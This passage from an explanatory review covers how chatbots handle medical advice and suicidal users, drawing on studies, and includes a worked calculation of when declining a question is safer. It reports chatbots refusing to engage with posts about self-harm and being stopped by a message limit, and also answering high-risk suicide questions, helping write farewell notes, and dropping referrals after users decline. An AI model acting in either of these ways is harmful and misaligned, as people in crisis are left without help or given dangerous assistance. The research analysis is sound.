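The real score also weights errors by severity. A severe error counts three times as much as a moderate one and 24 times as much as a mild one. If the harmful recommendation in the full reply were severe and everything else moderate, the reply's score would fall only to 0.76. Someone affected by that error might want a harsher penalty, so it makes sense to report dangerous recommendations separately as well.

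Most of the severe errors were omissions, especially among the weaker systems. Prompting general-purpose models for a complete answer helped. The clinical tools did best even though any library has gaps, so a restricted chatbot's answers don't have to be incomplete. Wu and colleagues suspect that these tools are already instructed to give thorough advice, in which case the library may explain only part of their better performance.

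The omission figures are probably somewhat too high because the automatic grader often marked an action as missing if the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the reply might arrange without being told, though a patient might not.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice from a chatbot. Wu and colleagues randomly varied which resources 101 generalist physicians could use on these cases. The physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate steps that it had suggested.

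### What happens in a crisis

In 2025, chatbots often handled suicidal users badly, both by answering dangerous questions and by failing to direct people to help. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* describes a study in which ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, yet was reluctant to answer when asked for the best online resources for suicidal thoughts. It seems to have avoided the subject of therapy more than dangerous subjects. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that in a test with simulated teenagers, general-purpose chatbots failed to suggest a helpline or similar resource in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. Product design could also prevent users from getting help. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn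 told Claude that she was suicidal and needed help at once, and was told that she had reached her message limit.

Chatbots' first replies have improved a great deal since then. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of cases it did so immediately. The simulated user then declined up to ten times, as long as the chatbot kept recommending help.

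After the user first declined outside help, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always kept recommending it through all ten refusals. Neither approach is clearly right. The Claude models went on asking whether the user was safe in nearly every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was making that difficult in only 2.0% of them.

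The chatbots that gave up soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as a source of support for the user. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version persisted less. A regulator that checks only for a helpline number in the first reply would pass all 17 chatbots and miss that risk tends to grow over a conversation, as Weilnhammer and colleagues found. However, the scripted user always refused in the same words, and the consumer apps may add safeguards that these tests bypassed.

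Chatbots also miss signs of risk when a user asks for help with a task. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide, but most helped too readily with things like farewell notes when the user's distress should have been obvious. Some replies suggested getting support but also supplied the note, so a test that looked only for the suggestion would count them as safe.

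Some models still sometimes refuse to engage at all when people write about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts on these subjects. Depending on the collection of posts, the small model Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 21% to 28%, and Llama 3.1 8B with 10% to 19%. Most of the other models hardly ever refused. These refusals seem to use the same direction in the models' activations as refusals of harmful requests.

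When Goel and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction, the models engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. Telling a model that the post expressed suicidal thoughts had a similar effect. By contrast, clinician-written instructions on how to respond reduced both refusals and risky replies. An AI judge scored all the replies, so the results would be worth confirming with clinicians.

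### Chatbots and peer support

The realistic alternative to a guarded chatbot is often another person online, who may not reply. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) cites a finding that almost 35% of posts in health-related communities on Reddit get no reply. Goel and colleagues summarise a 2026 comparison by Saha and colleagues in which AI replies scored higher for empathy than human peers' replies but had less depth and contained fewer clarifying questions. A chatbot that does not ask what a person means by "I can't do this any more" is unlikely to learn how much danger they are in.

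*Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) reports that peer specialists, who use their own experience of mental illness to support others, also noticed a difference in language. Models often use words such as "patient" and "compliance" where peers would talk about choice and recovery. Training only on clinical text would probably make this worse. Forum text could supply the peers' language, but it also made the first version of Therabot sound hopeless, so developers have to select peers' replies carefully.

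### The case for referral

A chatbot can't examine anyone, stay with them overnight or take away their tablets. A doctor who believes that a patient is about to attempt suicide can have them held for their own protection. Mehrotra, a physician quoted in The Standard, pointed out that chatbots have no such responsibility and have mostly "put it right back on the person". That is a criticism of how chatbots refer people to help, but it is also the best reason for them to do so, because nobody can act if the person has told only a chatbot.

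*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) draws on guidelines from mental health first aid, which teaches people without clinical training to support someone in distress. Practitioners and people who have had the condition agreed on the guidelines, and each piece of advice needed support from 80% of both groups. The guidelines tell helpers to suggest professional care when symptoms last or disrupt daily life, and not to attempt a diagnosis. They also tell helpers to offer support immediately, so a referral is meant to be in addition to a conversation.

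Benson and colleagues tested eight models with 840 short messages about symptoms of depression and anxiety, at four levels of severity. The models made referrals much more often for mild symptoms than for none. As symptoms worsened beyond mild, some models made more referrals and others barely changed. Instructing a model to play a fictional character substantially reduced referrals, which is worrying because companion apps are built around such characters. But a higher referral rate is not always better, because someone who has slept badly for one night needs a different reply from someone who has slept badly for a month.

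### When declining is safer

Whether it is safer to decline a question depends on what the person does next. A small calculation shows how much. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about a problem that needs attention. All of the figures here are illustrative:

| | General chatbot | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 950 | 600 |
| Dangerous answers | 38 | 3 |
| Questions declined | 50 | 400 |

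By a count of dangerous answers, the restricted chatbot is more than twelve times as safe. The expected number of people who come to serious harm is

$$H=D\,m+U\,(1-g)\,n$$

Here $D$ is the number of dangerous answers and $m$ the chance that one of them leads to serious harm. $U$ is the number of people turned away, $g$ the share of them who get good help elsewhere, and $n$ the chance of serious harm for those who don't. The formula assumes that every other answer solves the problem. With $m$ at 25% and $n$ at 5%, the results are:

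| Share of people turned away who get good help | Harmed with the general chatbot | Harmed with the restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| One third | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 11.8 | 18.8 |

With these figures, the restricted chatbot is safer only if more than half of the people it turns away find good help. The threshold depends on how dangerous it is to go without help. If $n$ were 1%, the restricted chatbot would be safer even if nobody found help. If $n$ were 20%, it would be safer only if more than 87.5% did. Declining therefore makes the most sense when a question can wait, and the least when someone is in the position of Gringras's patient, who would run out of alprazolam before seeing a psychiatrist.

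There is little evidence about the real value of $g$. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) identifies only one study of what people do after seeing a crisis line's details. About a third said they would follow through, but the study did not check how many called. Nepal and colleagues add that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. If so, $g$ is lowest where $n$ is highest, and an average across all users would make refusals look safer than they are for the people in most danger.

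A developer can also try to raise $g$. A chatbot could ask whether the person is afraid of the cost or of being sent to hospital, help them plan what to say, and stay in the conversation while they call. Nobody has shown that this works, and the simulated conversations can't show whether it does, because scripted users don't make real calls. A company could find out by asking real users, with their consent, whether they reached anyone.
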